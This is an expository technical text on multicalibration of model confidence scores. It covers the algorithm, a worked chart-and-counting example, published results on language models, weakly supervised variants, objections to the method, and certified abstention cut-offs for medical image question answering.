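Separate corrections work only if each question belongs to one group. Suppose a model answers 400 questions about pictures, each with a confidence of 0.80. It correctly answers 70 of 100 chart questions that don't require counting, 50 of 100 chart questions that do, 80 of 100 photograph questions that require counting, and 80 of 100 other questions. Overall, it is overconfident by 0.20 on chart questions and by 0.15 on counting questions.

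Fitting a shift for each group and applying both lowers confidence to 0.65 for counting in photographs, where 0.80 was correct, and to 0.45 for counting on charts, which is slightly too low. One could instead treat each combination of groups as its own group. That gives four combinations here, but 20 overlapping groups can give more than a million, and most would contain no labelled answers.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a requirement that handles overlap, which they called multicalibration. Confidence is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

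| P(correct | confidence = v, question in g) − v | ≤ α

for every group g in the collection and every confidence value v, where α is a small tolerance. The formal definition allows exceptions for values that very few answers have.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were motivated by fairness. Suppose most people in a community are unlikely to repay a loan, and a bank assigns every member the community's average probability of repayment. The bank's predictions are calibrated for the community, but members who would repay can't get a loan. Multicalibration prevents this if the collection of groups includes one made up of those members, defined, for example, by income and employment. Calibration on every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, so they limit the collection to groups that a fairly simple rule can identify from the available data, such as those defined by any combination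 of four recorded attributes.

### The algorithm

The basic algorithm repeatedly finds and removes the worst violation. A cell is the set of labelled answers in one group at one confidence level.

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each cell, multiply its share of all labelled answers by its squared gap between accuracy and confidence. Find the cell with the largest result.
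3. If the result is below a chosen limit, stop. Otherwise add the signed gap to the confidence of every answer in the cell, and return to step 2.

The program has to save these shifts in order. To correct the confidence in a new answer, the method in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) applies the saved shifts one at a time, in that order.

Each shift lowers the Brier score by a known amount. Suppose a cell holds a share s of all answers and has accuracy a. If every answer in it has confidence u, the average squared error in the cell is

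(u − a)² + a(1 − a)

Changing u from its old value v to a removes the first term and leaves the second as it was. Nothing changes outside the cell, so the Brier score over all answers falls by

s × (a − v)²

Step 2 maximises this quantity. The Brier score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so if every shift lowers it by at least ε, there are at most 1/ε shifts. Rounding after each shift weakens this bound slightly. For a tolerance of α and a grid about equally fine, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds, which is 400 for a tolerance of 0.1.

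It also follows that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy, at least as measured by the Brier score on the labelled data. But it makes the predictor more complex, according to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023).

In the example, the collection consists of chart questions and counting questions:

| Questions | Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
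|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts without counting | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Counting on charts | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counting in photographs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Other questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.2200 | 0.2000 | 0.1975 | 0.1950 |

At the start, charts score 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.020 in step 2 and counting scores 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011. Charts have the higher score, so round 1 lowers the confidence of all 200 chart answers to their accuracy, 0.60.

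The counting questions about photographs are still at 0.80 confidence and need no change. Those about charts are now at 0.60, but only half of the answers are right, so their cell's score is 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025. Round 2 lowers them to 0.50. This creates a new gap among the charts, because the chart answers still at 0.60 are right 70% of the time. Round 3 raises these to 0.70, and every cell is then calibrated.

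### Tests on language models

Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration to language-model confidence. They tested it on four text-only models and six sets of questions, with P(true) as the starting confidence score. They formed groups either by clustering similar questions or by using tags from a language model.

The basic algorithm overfits. Some cells hold few labelled answers, so their measured accuracy is partly luck, and a shift that fits them can make confidence in new answers less accurate. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes. The most helpful was to correct all answers in a group above or below some confidence level, instead of only those at one level, so that each correction uses more data. Their version also fits a curve to these answers, as Platt scaling does, instead of shifting their confidence by a constant. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation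 questions no longer falls, or when the next cell is too small.

The table shows averages over the four models on MMLU. The last column averages the published squared calibration errors of 16 topics.

| Correction | Brier score | Squared calibration error by topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Platt-style curve, no groups | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression with a term for each group | 0.224 | 0.027 |
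| Basic multicalibration | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Modified multicalibration | 0.225 | 0.023 |

Basic multicalibration had a worse Brier score than the Platt-style curve on all six datasets. The modified version was never worse than the curve, but its score was better by at most 0.004, so a correction that ignores groups would have achieved nearly all of the improvement. The modified version did have a lower calibration error than the curve on all 16 topics, though on "miscellaneous" questions both were worse than no correction.

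Fedorova and colleagues applied the basic algorithm to answers from the text-only Qwen3-8B, grouping them by topic, by features of the model's written reasoning, or by both. The table shows Brier scores on held-out questions.

| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for all) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
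| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. Calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so most of this gain probably comes from better discrimination, meaning that answers on the same topic that used to get the same confidence now get different ones. On three of the four datasets, topics added almost nothing once the reasoning groups were included. Correcting for the reasoning groups alone also calibrated confidence within topics better than a single correction did, although the algorithm had no information about topics.

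Fedorova and colleagues also prove that an extra group can lower the Brier score only if it reveals an error that the existing groups don't. Either at some step its correction must be larger than any other available, or confidence must still be miscalibrated on it at the end. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Correcting without full labels

All of these methods need answers that someone has marked right or wrong. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that less information can be enough. One version uses only some confirmed positive cases, a separate unlabelled sample, and the overall share of positives.

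To apply this to a model's answers, suppose 60% of all answers are right, and 10% of the confirmed right answers are about charts and have a confidence of 0.90. Then 6% of all answers are right and fall in this cell. If 8% of the unlabelled sample falls in the cell, its accuracy is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, and the signed gap is −0.15. The algorithm can then lower confidence in the cell even though nobody has marked a wrong answer. But the result depends heavily on the overall share of right answers. If that share is only 50%, accuracy in the cell is 0.625.

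Futami and Ishida tested this on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, with an image classifier instead of a multimodal language model. They used the full labels only to check the corrected confidence. Given the same limited labels, their method reduced multicalibration error about as well as Platt scaling in several tests, and Platt scaling was particularly good at reducing ECE. Temperature scaling was less reliable. None of the methods lowered accuracy much. The approach handles only two-way labels, which suits right and wrong answers, but it requires the overall accuracy on new questions, which a user often doesn't know.

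### Objections

Platt scaling's good results are consistent with a broader objection that ordinary recalibration is often enough. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of tables, text and images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared methods by the smooth ECE of the worst group. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration was no better than training alone. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration and have no settings to tune, whereas the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings. Multicalibration did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. It also helped the larger vision and language models, though the largest had 90 million parameters, which is tiny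 by current standards.

In theory, training alone can correct confidence group by group. If confidence is wrong on an easily identified group, correcting it would lower the training loss, so a network that has minimised its loss well should have few such errors left. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this argument, though Hansen and colleagues caution that the proofs assume an idealised form of training.

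This objection is weaker for multimodal language models. Their ordinary training doesn't usually minimise the error of the confidence they state, so the theoretical argument doesn't apply directly. Hansen and colleagues also held out some of the available training data for multicalibration. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes their result as showing that ordinary training and calibration are sometimes better than splitting the data like this. Someone who uses a closed model can't retrain it, so using labelled answers for multicalibration doesn't take data away from training. It still makes sense to try Platt scaling first and check whether any group remains badly calibrated.

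The number of labels needed is a more serious obstacle. Khan and Misri needed only about 10 labelled items per group to fit a temperature, and with 40 or more, Platt scaling did better. But those groups didn't overlap, and each fit had only one or two parameters. Hansen and colleagues report that the theoretical guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(α⁴λ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and λ is the width of a confidence bin. With both at 0.1, this is about 316,000, before any constant factor. Real data usually require fewer examples than this worst case, and newer algorithms need fewer in theory, but a benchmark with a few hundred questions is still too small to correct confidence in many groups.

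The program must also be able to tell which groups a new question belongs to. If a hospital doesn't record a patient's age, a correction by age can't be applied there. Tags avoid this problem, but the guarantee then applies to questions tagged as being about charts, and some tags may be wrong.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for groups in the chosen collection. If the collection in the example had contained only charts, the algorithm would have stopped after round 1, leaving the model still overconfident by 0.10 on chart counting questions and underconfident by 0.10 on other chart questions. Hansen and colleagues point out that an imperfect predictor nearly always fails on some group, even if that group is just the set of all its errors. An omitted language or type of scan would be a legitimate group, unlike the set of errors.

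The correction can also work less well when the questions change. When Khan and Misri converted some of their texts to capital letters, Laya's average group ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original texts lowered it to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised texts lowered it to 0.116.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Someone who only has to decide which answers to accept doesn't need an accurate confidence for every answer. Khan and Misri looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers at 10%. With one cut-off on Laya's original confidence, the system could accept only 6.9% of answers. A separate cut-off for each group raised this to 45.4%, almost the same as correcting the confidence and then using one cut-off (46.3%). None of these rules reliably met the target, and their actual error rates were 13.0%, 10.3% and 10.5% respectively.

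*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied cut-offs that come with a statistical guarantee. Unlike the multicalibration studies, it tested multimodal language models, using five open models and three sets of questions about medical images. The labelled questions represent those that a hospital might label itself.

The procedure tries 100 cut-offs. For each one, it counts the errors among the labelled answers above the cut-off and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. The limits are set so that, with 95% probability, all 100 hold at once. Among the cut-offs whose limit is within the tolerance, the procedure picks the one that accepts the most answers. If none qualifies, the model must abstain on everything.

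This is a demanding test. By the standard formula for this limit, a cut-off that accepts 100 labelled answers qualifies for a 20% tolerance only if at most 6 of them are wrong. A 5% tolerance would require about 170 accepted answers with no errors.

A hospital can use all its labels to choose the cut-off, or use half of them to retrain a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The original probes were trained on questions about everyday photographs. The table shows the share of answers that one cut-off for all five models could accept at a 20% tolerance.

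| Benchmark | Labelled questions | Token entropy, all labels for the cut-off | Retrained probe, half for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

No shared cut-off qualified on any benchmark with 250 labels or fewer. In the main comparison, no shared cut-off qualified at a 10% tolerance with any label budget, and neither shared nor single-model cut-offs qualified at 5%.

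The results for single models were often better, but retraining the probe did not always help. On SLAKE with 1,000 labels, retraining raised the share of questions InternVL3.5-14B could answer from 30.5% to 70%. But with 500 labels, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 48.7% to 5.1%, because too few labels remained to certify the cut-off.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a simple rule without this guarantee, which chose the cut-off at which the labelled answers had an error rate of 20% or less. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 53% of cases with this rule and in 1 of 210 cases with the certified cut-offs.

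ECE was a poor guide to how many answers a cut-off could safely accept. On SLAKE, one of the original probes had an ECE of only 0.031, but its certified cut-off accepted just 7.6% of answers. A cut-off on token entropy, which isn't a probability and so has no ECE, accepted 11.5% with the same labels. A cut-off depends on whether the most confident answers are nearly all right.

Much of what the retrained probe learned may be which kinds of question the models often get wrong. On SLAKE, a classifier given only the question text ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original probe did (AUROC 0.786 against 0.695). Adding the original probe's score to this classifier raised the share of answers that could be accepted to 29.2%, not far below the retrained probe's 37.6%. On the other two benchmarks, the same combination could certify almost no answers, so the retrained probe must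 have learned more than question difficulty there.

The guarantee covers only future questions that resemble the labelled ones. A new scanner or a different mix of patients would require new labels. The guarantee may not extend even to new images, because SLAKE has nearly 12 questions per image and the labelled and test questions shared images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted images instead of questions as the independent units, the share fell from 37.6% to 30.6% for the retrained probe and from 6.8% to zero for the original probe.

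The guarantee limits only the average error rate, not the rate in each group. When Khan and Misri applied a single cut-off to corrected confidence, with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among accepted answers was 15% for questions with 11 or more options. A hospital that wanted the guarantee for each type of scan would need enough labelled questions about each type to certify a separate cut-off for it.
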